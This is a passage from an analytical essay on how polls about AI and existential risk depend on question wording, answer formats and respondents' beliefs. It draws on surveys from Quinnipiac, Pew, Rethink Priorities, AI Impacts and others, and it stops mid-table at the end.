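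If a "don't know" option removes people from the two sides and causes nobody to switch, it can't reverse a lead larger than the share of people who take it. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at most 27% were not. Suppose the option removed 43% of the sample, as it did for the Prague initiative, and all of them had said "concerned". The concerned would still lead by 30% to 27%. The 73% figure could therefore be far too high, but the concerned would probably still be the larger group. A much smaller loss could overturn a closer result, such as the 48% to 31% lead for a pause that Public First found that month.

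Averages can also hide larger effects of a "don't know" option among people who know little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien gave respondents a five-question quiz. Among those who got at most one answer right, opinion on the estate tax was split almost evenly when they had to choose a side. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who still chose a side wanted to keep the tax. On abortion and an infrastructure law, offering "don't know" reversed whether well-informed or poorly informed people were more supportive. Comparisons of AI opinion by education or income may also depend on whether a poll offers "don't know", especially on technical proposals.

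### Asking for a probability

A question about p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, doesn't have two opposing sides, so a poll can show only how high the answers are. The answer format can change that level a lot. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes an early, informal test from 2024. The group questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. It called the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

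Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose from buttons showing ranges. Each person then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

The average answer was 24%, more than twice the median of 11%, because a minority gave very high numbers. From the same data, a journalist could write that Americans see a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, or that half of them put the chance at about one in nine or lower.

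People gave substantially lower answers with buttons than with the other formats. Nathan Young, who ran the poll with a colleague, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small probabilities seem more acceptable. Button answers are also ranges, which somebody has to convert into single numbers. When AI Impacts calculated how far people's answers had moved, it used something like the geometric mean of each range. For the 5–25% button that is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, while the ordinary midpoint is 15%. If AI Impacts used the same rule for its overall figures, the median of 11% may partly result from the conversion.

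The Forecasting Research Institute had reported a far larger format effect in 2023. When it asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The question covered extinction from any cause, and the examples may have mattered as much as the format. One plausible explanation is that people seldom see percentages below 1 in daily life, so they write 1% or 5% when they mean "extremely unlikely". When they see an example such as "1 in 300,000", they can tell that 1 in 20 is a high risk.

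A question that names AI also suggests the idea to people who might not have thought of it. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, let people answer in their own words, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI among the risks, according to Rethink Priorities. People can fear something without bringing it up themselves, but these figures are far below the large majorities who say they are concerned when asked about AI directly.

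The rest of the AI Impacts poll raises doubts about how much people meant by their numbers. In the first round, each argument for AI being dangerous came with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If the 28 who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. In the later rounds, which had no counterarguments, answers rose overall. In the largest of these, 20% of people raised their number, 15% lowered it and 65% repeated it, for an average rise of about 1.3 points. Whether people raised or lowered their answers seems to have depended on whether they saw a rebuttal, but the comparison is between separate rounds rather than randomly assigned groups, and the gap between 20% and 15% is small enough to be chance.

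One of the eleven texts was a control. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from bottom at raising their p(doom). The arguments that AI Impacts considered weak also ranked low at raising p(doom), so changes in p(doom) may contain a little information that the "compelling" ratings lack. With only about 45 people per text, neither ranking is reliable, and some individual answers are hard to interpret. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

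The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom). A reader of the poll suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts assign to extinction. That is below the poll's median, so people who moved towards the experts' number would often have lowered their estimates.

A public p(doom) figure is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question, the answer format, and both the average and the median. Comparing figures from the same question and format is safer than relying on a single figure. If the same question with the same text box gave a higher median two years later, or a higher median among women than among men, the format could not easily explain the difference.

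### Human-like descriptions of AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of wording. Critics often complain that journalists and companies mislead the public by describing AI systems as though they were people, and the experiment tested whether such language changes survey answers. 718 Americans received packets of articles about either recommendation systems or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each packet came in two versions with the same substance. For example, one version claimed that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

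Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as responsibility for harm, loss of human control and the replacement of workers. The researchers compared the changes in the two groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real effect than no effect, or the reverse. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

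Participants' views could still change. After another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, they rated AI's effect on society worse and had less confidence in safety testing.

The result on loss of control, the measure closest to existential risk, was inconclusive for articles on language models alone. The study also varied the texts people read beforehand, not the survey questions. It is still relevant to Monmouth's gloomy result of January 2023. If human-like language has so little effect by itself, the phrase "computers that can think for themselves" may have mattered because it described a more powerful technology.

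### Slaughterhouse bans and AI pauses

Answers can change much more when a new wording alters what people think they are agreeing to. The best-known warning comes from polls about farming. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reported a survey of 1,094 US adults by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. Among those with an opinion, 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming, 47.4% a ban on slaughterhouses and 32.5% a ban on all animal farming. Yet 97.5% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody had the right to tell them what to do about it. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, with those about bans coming after several on eating less meat and on the treatment and suffering of farmed animals.

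Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes how Norwood and Murray repeated an earlier survey question in 2018 and again found 47% support for banning slaughterhouses. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed, and that they could not eat meat without them. More than a quarter said they had not, and excluding them reduced support to 34%. The true figure may be lower still, because people have an obvious reason to claim they understood.

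Rethink Priorities ran two surveys of its own in 2022. Its question presented the slaughterhouse ban as a proposal in Congress, explained what slaughterhouses are, gave an argument on each side and offered "don't know" as an answer. In the first survey, of 700 people, support was 20.4%, or 7.9% in a random half who also had to explain their answer. The margins of error overlapped, so it is unclear how much asking for reasons affected support. In the second survey, all 2,698 people had to explain their answers, and 15.7% supported the ban while 67.7% opposed it.

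In the original survey the two sides were almost level, but with the fuller question opponents led by more than four to one. The Sentience Institute had repeated its survey in later years and got similar results each time, which made the finding look solid. But repeating a survey shows only that the same wording produces similar results. Researchers have to ask the question in a different way, which psychologists call a conceptual replication, to find out whether the answers mean what they seem to mean.

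The lower figure isn't necessarily the true one, because the new question changed several things at once and other arguments might have given other results. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city. But that campaign was about keeping slaughterhouses away from residents, and it didn't threaten anyone's meat supply.

Evidence so far suggests that support for restricting AI is less likely than the slaughterhouse results to reflect misunderstanding. Rethink Priorities designed its April 2023 poll partly as a conceptual replication of an earlier YouGov poll. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) reports that 51% of Americans would support a temporary pause on some kinds of AI research. The level of support varied with the question, but supporters outnumbered opponents across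 different framings and surveys.

David Moss, who contributed to the slaughterhouse study at Rethink Priorities, accepts that some poll questions produce misleadingly high support. But he expects a smaller gap between stated and real support for AI policy than for a ban on factory farming. Most people who say they favour that ban still buy meat, so it conflicts with their interests in a way that he thinks a pause on AI does not. He also says people may feel that they ought to condemn factory farming, whereas Rethink Priorities looked briefly for a similar pressure in answers about AI and found none in either direction.

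His first reason depends on what would stop. If companies paused training of more powerful systems, people would miss out on future benefits but keep the chatbots they already use. Someone who hopes that AI will soon cure a relative's illness might still count that as a serious loss. A proposal to withdraw AI tools that people already rely on at work would be a closer parallel to the slaughterhouse question.

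## What respondents say they had in mind

Wording experiments show that answers change, but not what people were thinking when they answered. To learn that, researchers have to ask them, either with an open question, which people answer in their own words, or through an interviewer who asks what they meant by an answer. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a paper about a questionnaire on lucky discoveries, describes the two main techniques of such "cognitive interviewing". Respondents think aloud as they answer, and the interviewer probes further when their remarks are unclear.

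These interviews can expose faulty questions. In *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), eight software engineers at Google thought aloud over survey questions, some about attitudes to AI. They struggled with questions that were vague or asked two things at once, including some that other researchers had already published. The public is unlikely to find such questions easier.

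### Reasons people make up afterwards

People can explain an answer fluently without knowing the real reason for it, which is the main weakness of asking them to explain. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and explain them by working out what would plausibly have caused them. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on invented explanations that people sincerely believe, retells their best-known experiment. Participants chose from four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but did not mention position in their reasons.

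People will even defend an opinion they have just rejected. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said. Strong opinions only partly helped people notice, since participants missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an end of the scale. The size of the effect varies with the procedure. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two later experiments on political attitudes, in which participants corrected 12% and 41% of the reversals.

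Interviews are still useful, because these doubts are mostly about whether people know what caused their answers. A person may be wrong about why she agreed with a statement and still remember that she was picturing ChatGPT at the time. Zaller and Feldman's interviews suggested that people who explain an answer afterwards are partly justifying it. But Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that asking for reasons first can change the attitude itself, at least for a while. For example, someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject, and then like the painting less.

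### An AI interviewer asks what people were picturing

In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks (42% to 41%), while Pew Research Center found that people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by five to one. Second Raven tried to explain the difference in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* On October 30, 2025, it asked 500 US adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing.

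Most respondents had been picturing chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT. Other answers included AI used in medicine, devices that track exercise, virtual assistants and the algorithms behind search engines, and some people imagined an abstract or futuristic AI unlike anything they used. Answers differed most by whether people had considered effects on society. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance or the concentration of AI's gains in large companies. In that group, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

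The second group had only about 180 people, so its eight-point lead for disagreement could easily be due to chance. But 62% of the first group agreed, compared with 31% of the second, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

This could help to reconcile the two polls. Perhaps "products and services" makes people think of their own apps, while Pew's question about the increased use of AI makes them think of what it is doing to the country. The polls could then disagree without anyone contradicting themselves. Second Raven's figures allow a rough test of how much this could explain. If a share *s* of the public considers society, and the two groups answer as they did in the study, then

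agree = 62 − 31*s* and disagree = 10 + 29*s*, in percent.

With *s* at 0.36, this gives 51% to 20%, close to the 50% to 20% that Second Raven found overall. The two sides would be equal only if *s* reached about 0.87. Even if everyone considered society, the result would be 31% to 39%, a much narrower margin than Pew's 10% to 50%. So differences in what people consider could explain part of the gap between the polls, but not most of it. Pew also asked about feelings, and someone can believe AI does more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited about having more of it.

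Second Raven also didn't ask anyone Pew's question, so it is unclear whether that question makes people think about society. It might do the opposite, since it asks about AI "in daily life". In Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the questions on AI begin with a definition whose examples are recognising speech and pictures, which sound more like phone features than a force in society. Second Raven didn't reproduce the even split in the Ipsos poll either. It calls its own result familiar, but twice as many people disagreed in the Ipsos poll, a larger share than disagreed even among Second Raven's respondents who had considered society.

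Second Raven believes that thinking about society makes people gloomier. That may be right, but the study can't show it because it did not assign anyone to think about society. People who already dislike AI may mention jobs and surveillance because these are respectable reasons to, especially when the interviewer asks what they had in mind only after they have answered. A programmer who saves several hours a week by using a chatbot may like AI and think first of her own work, without either causing the other. The way Second Raven sorted the answers might also have produced the result. Every societal effect it mentions is a harm, and its article does not explain how it would have classified someone who hoped that AI would cure diseases for everyone.

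An experiment could settle this by asking a random half of respondents to think about their own lives, and the other half about the country, before everyone answers the same question. The result would help assess Second Raven's forecast that favourable poll results will shift as more Americans consider AI's effects on society. If people mention society because they already dislike AI, drawing attention to those effects may change little.

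### What people count as AI

GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published a survey of 2,000 Americans in 2019, well before chatbots became popular. Each respondent saw one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and ticked which of ten technologies used it. Answers differed by term for nine of the ten technologies, including Google Search, Netflix recommendations and driverless cars, so people did not treat the four terms as synonyms. Some missing ticks seem to have come from inattention rather than ignorance, because people who finished unusually fast or slowly were more likely to leave out obvious choices.

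Respondents to the same survey said whether the technology should be carefully managed. Naming AI, robots or both in the question made no detectable difference to their answers, so we can infer little from their agreement about which technology they wanted managed.

Many people also don't recognise the AI in products they use. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese, Gallup, 2025) found that nearly all Americans used products with AI features but 64% did not realise it. A respondent who says that AI has done nothing for her may therefore not be counting products such as her map app.

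In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 US adults from a representative panel what first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 29% mentioned robots. Some answers contained what researchers call a frame, a basic storyline that gives an issue its meaning. AI appeared as a tool of social progress in 9% of answers, and as a Pandora's box, a source of dangers that people cannot put back, in 13%. About 3% of all respondents mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

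On a five-point scale of support for AI, people who mentioned progress scored 0.39 points higher than otherwise similar people, and those who mentioned a Pandora's box scored 0.26 points lower. Another 11% brought up science fiction, often the *Terminator* films, but they were no more hostile to AI than anyone else. This is some evidence against the idea that people oppose AI because of films they have seen. News stories about AI in those months used the progress frame more often than the Pandora's box frame, so people weren't simply repeating the balance of the news.

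By 2023, chatbots had given people a more familiar example of AI. ChatGPT was the example that stood out most when American focus groups discussed faked videos in the study *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 new people in most months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. After removing 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's writing, they had nearly 12,000 metaphors, which they sorted into 20 main types, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

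Cheng and colleagues then used language models to score how human and how warm each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Together, the scores and the types of metaphor accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Yet Pew's measure of concern barely moved in those months. If both results are right, people came to picture AI as friendlier without worrying less about its spread, which is hard to explain if one general feeling shapes every answer. The comparison is rough, because Cheng and colleagues used an opt-in sample and asked for a metaphor for how AI works, which probably made people think of tools they knew.

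### Beliefs about how chatbots work

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the answers to the questions about chatbots. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer knew how they do it.

| Question | Best answer | Other answers |
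|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in millions of answers: 23% |
| What happens when a chatbot replies? | It guesses which words should come next: 28% | It looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; it follows a prewritten script: 21%; a human writes the reply: 6% |

The public did hardly better on the second question than the 25% expected from guessing at random among its four answers. Regular users did no better, at 27%. But people were not choosing at random, since the database was by far the most popular answer.

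That mistake is understandable, because many chatbots do search the web before they reply, and Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that 65% of US adults at least sometimes see AI-written summaries in search results. A person can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the word "hallucination", so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. That conclusion rests on a question about what the word means, in which only 51% chose the right answer and 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind.

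A mistaken idea of how AI works undermines a person's view of the risk only if the view depends on that idea. In an open answer to a 2025 Pew survey, a man in his sixties wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He expected the technology to advance faster than anyone could anticipate its effects, so he thought laws and safeguards would be very hard to put in place. This is a coherent argument about institutions, and it would still hold if he were wrong about databases. A fear that criminals will use AI to copy people's voices doesn't depend on a correct idea of how AI works either.

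Confidence that AI will stay under control often depends on the belief that programmers wrote its rules. If they had, they could find and delete any dangerous ones, but developers train these systems on data, so nobody has a list of rules to check. Someone who feels safe because of this belief would lose that reason if the mistake were corrected. His beliefs may still be coherent, because he reasons consistently from a false premise. A researcher could find out how common this is by checking whether people who chose the "rules" answer worry less about losing control of AI, but Mishra does not report that comparison.

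Experts are also divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Since many of these experts hadn't heard of a standard argument for the danger, unfamiliarity with it is a poor reason to dismiss the public's opinion in particular.

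### Why people rate the risks high

The Pew survey that quoted the man in his sixties asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society, then asked those who gave high or low ratings for their main reason. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of US adults rated the risks high. Of these, 27% said that AI would weaken human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% mentioned doubts about people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

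About one adult in ten therefore both rated the risks high and gave control as a reason, and some of them, like the man quoted above, meant slow regulation rather than rebellious machines. That is far below the 73% who said in Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll that they were concerned about human survival, but people can have worries besides their main reason. AI researchers also rarely put extinction first. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking more than 4,000 of them in 2024 what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named an existential risk, and 4% named alignment or control.

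One of Pew's results does suggest that some people answer from a general feeling about AI. Among people who rated AI's benefits low, about a third said this was because AI would erode human abilities and connections. That was also the most common reason people gave for rating its risks high. Naming a harm is an odd way to explain a low rating of benefits, unless people are using both questions to say that they dislike AI.

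### Why some people reject the warning about extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and 31% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the explanations of those who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

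| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| AI will be under our control | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | 1% |

Respondents who disagreed often objected mainly to the comparison with other risks. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad", and others thought climate change was more urgent. Among disagreeing respondents younger than the median age, 43% mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older ones. People who object to the ranking may still favour action on AI, so the share who reject the statement is larger than the share who dismiss the danger. Some who denied that AI would cause extinction also wanted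 it carefully monitored, or feared what governments would do with it.

Those who answered "not yet" often left an assumption unstated. One complained that Siri could not even take down a text message reliably. That is a reason to think Siri is harmless now, but it bears on future policy only if progress will be slow or there will be time to respond later. Rethink Priorities notes that respondents may have believed these things without writing them down. The survey used a single text box, with no follow-up question to check whether they did.

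Several people who expected AI to stay under control thought that a machine could do only what people had programmed it to do. That they were mistaken doesn't show whether they also found the belief comforting. A third of Searchlight's respondents made the same mistake about how AI learns to write. Another respondent, who admitted they didn't fully understand AI, asked why people couldn't just switch off the computer running it. This is a reasonable question about a specific step in the argument that AI is dangerous, and it shows more thought than the brief dismissals.

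A smaller group argued that AI could not be dangerous because it has no consciousness or emotions. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) concludes that most laypeople do not believe current systems are sentient in any morally important way. Since large majorities are still concerned about AI, many people must either think that AI could do harm without feelings or expect later systems to have them. People are more divided on whether AI has aims of its own. In September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* found that 37% of Americans thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions and 47% thought it did not, though only 353 people answered.

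Much less is known about why people accepted the CAIS statement. Rethink Priorities did not sort their explanations into themes, but noted that many repeated that AI was risky. Respondents might write that because they feel only a vague unease, or because they have a detailed model of the danger and want to save time.

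## Whether the answers fit together

People's own explanations show only what they think to mention. Researchers can also put many questions to the same people and look for patterns, such as whether those who fear job losses also want to tax automation. Converse called such links constraint. Three statistical methods are common:

- A correlation measures how closely two answers go together. It is negative, down to −1, if one tends to fall as the other rises.
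- Factor analysis takes the correlations among many questions and works out how few underlying scales, or factors, could produce them. If people who worry about one thing tend to worry about everything, a single factor will account for much of the variation in their answers.
- Latent class analysis sorts people instead of questions. It looks for groups whose members answer alike, such as people who expect AI to destroy jobs but also to lower prices.

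All of these methods can show that answers go together, but none can show why.

### One feeling behind many answers

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and their colleagues proposed that people often judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it, which they called the affect heuristic. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, will see it as more useful and less dangerous than someone who dislikes it. In reality, risk and benefit often go together, because people mostly put up with dangerous things when they are useful. In experiments published in 2000, Finucane and colleagues told people only about a technology's benefits or only about its risks, and found that their judgments of the other often changed too. When people had to answer quickly, as they usually do in polls, they showed a stronger tendency to judge riskier technologies as less useful.

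*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found the same opposition in views of AI. In the survey, 1,100 German adults each read a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it happened.

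People who gave higher risk ratings on average tended to give lower usefulness ratings, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 119 academic AI experts, the correlation was only −0.30. Both correlations may be slightly overstated, since someone who happened to get frightening statements would give high risk ratings and low usefulness ratings whatever they felt about AI. But that applies to both groups, so it doesn't explain why the experts' correlation was weaker.

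Brauner and colleagues also compared statements instead of people. Developments that seemed riskier on average also seemed less useful, with almost the same correlation for the public (−0.52) and the experts (−0.53). Even careful judges would produce this result, because harmful developments are usually less useful. The public differs from the experts only in the comparison between people, where a general liking or dislike of AI would have its effect.

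Some of the averages suggest that people barely considered what a statement meant. On a scale from −100 to 100, the public gave AI destroying humanity an average score of −43, about the same as AI deciding whom to hire, promote and dismiss (−46) and much better than criminals misusing AI (−66). Experts gave extinction −81 and the hiring statement −22. Anyone who had thought about extinction would presumably rate it worse than automated hiring. Many people probably recognised each statement as something bad about AI and picked a moderately bad score. Half of them finished the whole survey, including 75 of these ratings, in less than ten minutes, which left little time to think about each one.

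People who worry more about one AI risk also tend to worry more about others. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 through its own recruitment platform. Participants rated 16 possible concerns, shown in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns included job losses, scams, superintelligence and the suffering of AI itself. Half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples.

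Every concern correlated positively with every other. The average correlation was 0.48, and one factor accounted for about half the variance in the answers. People who were unusually worried about people falling in love with chatbots also tended to be more worried about armed drones, though the two have little in common.

How much people said they knew about AI had no clear link with their overall concern (correlation −0.06). This is only weak evidence that their concern is a general feeling that doesn't depend on facts, because knowledge could alarm some people and reassure others, leaving the average unchanged. The sample also had few people at the extremes, with one claiming to know nothing about AI and ten calling themselves experts.

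A 2023 supplement to the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey found that US adults supported bans on very different things at similar rates. Of those surveyed, 63% supported banning the development of general AI smarter than humans, 70% a global ban on developing sentient AI, 71% a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids. Few people can have considered all of these proposals before. The institute suggests that support for the bans on enhanced humans and hybrids may reflect a general sense that all advanced AI is risky.

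Some people probably also tended to agree with whatever the question proposed. When the institute asked about support for regulation that slows AI development, 71% were in favour, but 37% were opposed when it asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, so the wording must have inflated them by at least eight points in total.

### Beliefs that go with particular policies

The best evidence for coherent models concerns the economy. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help or harm. They asked about prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether AI would replace workers or complement them by making them better at their jobs. In a paper for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, they used latent class analysis to sort people into four types. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) calls these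 types Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains.

These types predicted which policies people wanted. Substituters, who expect AI to replace workers, were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Complementers favoured policies that help people adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*.

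A general dislike of AI could explain why Substituters want to tax and regulate it, but not so easily why they want less immigration. Someone who expects jobs to become scarce has a reason to want fewer competitors for them. But Substituters may already have been more conservative or more anxious about money, in which case their views on immigration would have little to do with AI.

People's beliefs about AI's effects also seem to partly reflect a general feeling about it. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a significant portion of the public who expect AI both to replace workers and to harm consumers. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) writes that AI's supporters expect it to assist workers, lower prices and improve products. An economist might instead expect AI to be bad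 for workers and good for consumers, because companies replace workers largely to cut costs, and lower costs often mean lower prices. People who expect companies to keep the savings can consistently predict harm to both groups, but a general feeling about AI would also lead people to expect either all the good effects or all the bad ones.

People of some of the four types may have no model at all. Uncertains are unsure by definition. Magistro describes Skeptics as highly doubtful of AI's promised impacts, but the Russell Sage Foundation describes them as lacking decisive views. If the foundation is right, only Complementers and Substituters have definite beliefs about AI and the economy.

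The earlier version of the paper also found that these beliefs divided voters along party lines. Some people may therefore have picked up both the belief and the policy from their party, which is the social kind of constraint that Converse described. Two years later, Clearer Thinking found no link between politics and overall concern about AI, but more conservative people did worry less about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22).

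Elected politicians' views also vary with their economic beliefs. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. Both groups preferred policies that suited the effects they expected. The politicians most often thought AI would complement workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to expect AI to replace workers and to want protection from short-term harm.

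An important weakness of latent class analysis is that it can divide people into groups even if they differ only in how much they like AI. The groups would then be slices of one scale, from very negative to very positive. A group that doesn't fit on that scale would be better evidence for separate ways of thinking. *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues, found such a group in a survey of 2,700 Americans before ChatGPT existed. One of its five groups, "the ambivalent", saw both high risks and high benefits. The affect heuristic predicts that such people should be rare.

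O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, also found that a single scale would not explain people's views. They surveyed 3,524 US adults in May 2021 and analysed the answers with a structural equation model, in which researchers specify which answers may influence which others, then estimate how strong each influence is. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more supportive of using it, but this expectation had far less effect on whether they wanted it regulated.

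People who lived in cities, had higher incomes or had analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI and were more in favour of using it, but they were also more likely to want government regulation. Older and more conservative people were more hesitant about using AI but less supportive of regulating it. If people had answered from one general feeling about AI, those who liked it more would have wanted less regulation. Many people seem instead to have applied their existing views about government to AI, which requires some connected thinking but no knowledge of AI.

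The same survey also contains evidence that people's answers partly reflect a general feeling about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis and autonomous weapons, and described the advantages and dangers of each. Support for using and governing AI varied little across the uses, even among attentive respondents. A comparison group of 425 graduate students who had just taken an AI course distinguished much more sharply between them.

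Cultural values, such as individualism and scepticism about technology, also helped to predict people's attitudes. With these values included, the model explained 20% of the variation in support for regulation, up from 8%. But the questions measuring scepticism included "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", which is close to asking for the general feeling itself. The researchers also assumed that seeing benefits makes people support AI, but people who already support it may go looking for benefits.

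### Why one strong factor does not settle the matter

Travis M. treats Clearer Thinking's dominant factor and its positive correlations as two pieces of evidence for a general level of concern, but they are close to being the same fact. If all 16 answers correlated with each other at exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 0.51

of the variance, or about half.

The other half of the variance could reflect many specific beliefs or almost none. If people took the survey again a week later and their two answers to each question correlated at 0.7, about 30% of the variance would be noise. General concern accounts for about another 48%, which would leave about 22% for lasting views on particular dangers. If the correlation were only 0.5, almost nothing would be left. Clearer Thinking surveyed people only once, so its results fit either case.

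Even the shared half may not come from a feeling. Some people may habitually choose high numbers, which would make all their concerns look related. That habit can't explain the opposition between risk and benefit in Germany, because it would raise both. The factor could also reflect a coherent set of beliefs, since someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to worry more about jobs, weapons, surveillance and loss of control.

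A stronger correlation does not always mean more coherent beliefs. Converse found that politicians' answers were more closely linked than the public's, but in Germany experts' ratings of risk and benefit were less closely linked than the public's. An expert who thinks AI is both very useful and very dangerous weakens that correlation, even though the two beliefs are consistent.

A better test would use two beliefs that should go together if people simply dislike AI, but not if they reason coherently about it. One such pair is that AI will never be very capable and that superintelligence is a serious danger. Both are negative about AI, so people who simply dislike it should tend to agree with both. But a system that never becomes very capable can't become superintelligent, so people who reason from one belief to the other should fear superintelligence less if they doubt AI's abilities.

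Real people may be subject to both influences, which can cancel out. In this invented population of 1,000, half dislike AI and half like it:

| | Think AI will never be very capable | Think AI will become very capable |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike AI | 150 of 300 fear superintelligence (50%) | 150 of 200 fear it (75%) |
| Like AI | 10 of 100 fear it (10%) | 120 of 400 fear it (30%) |
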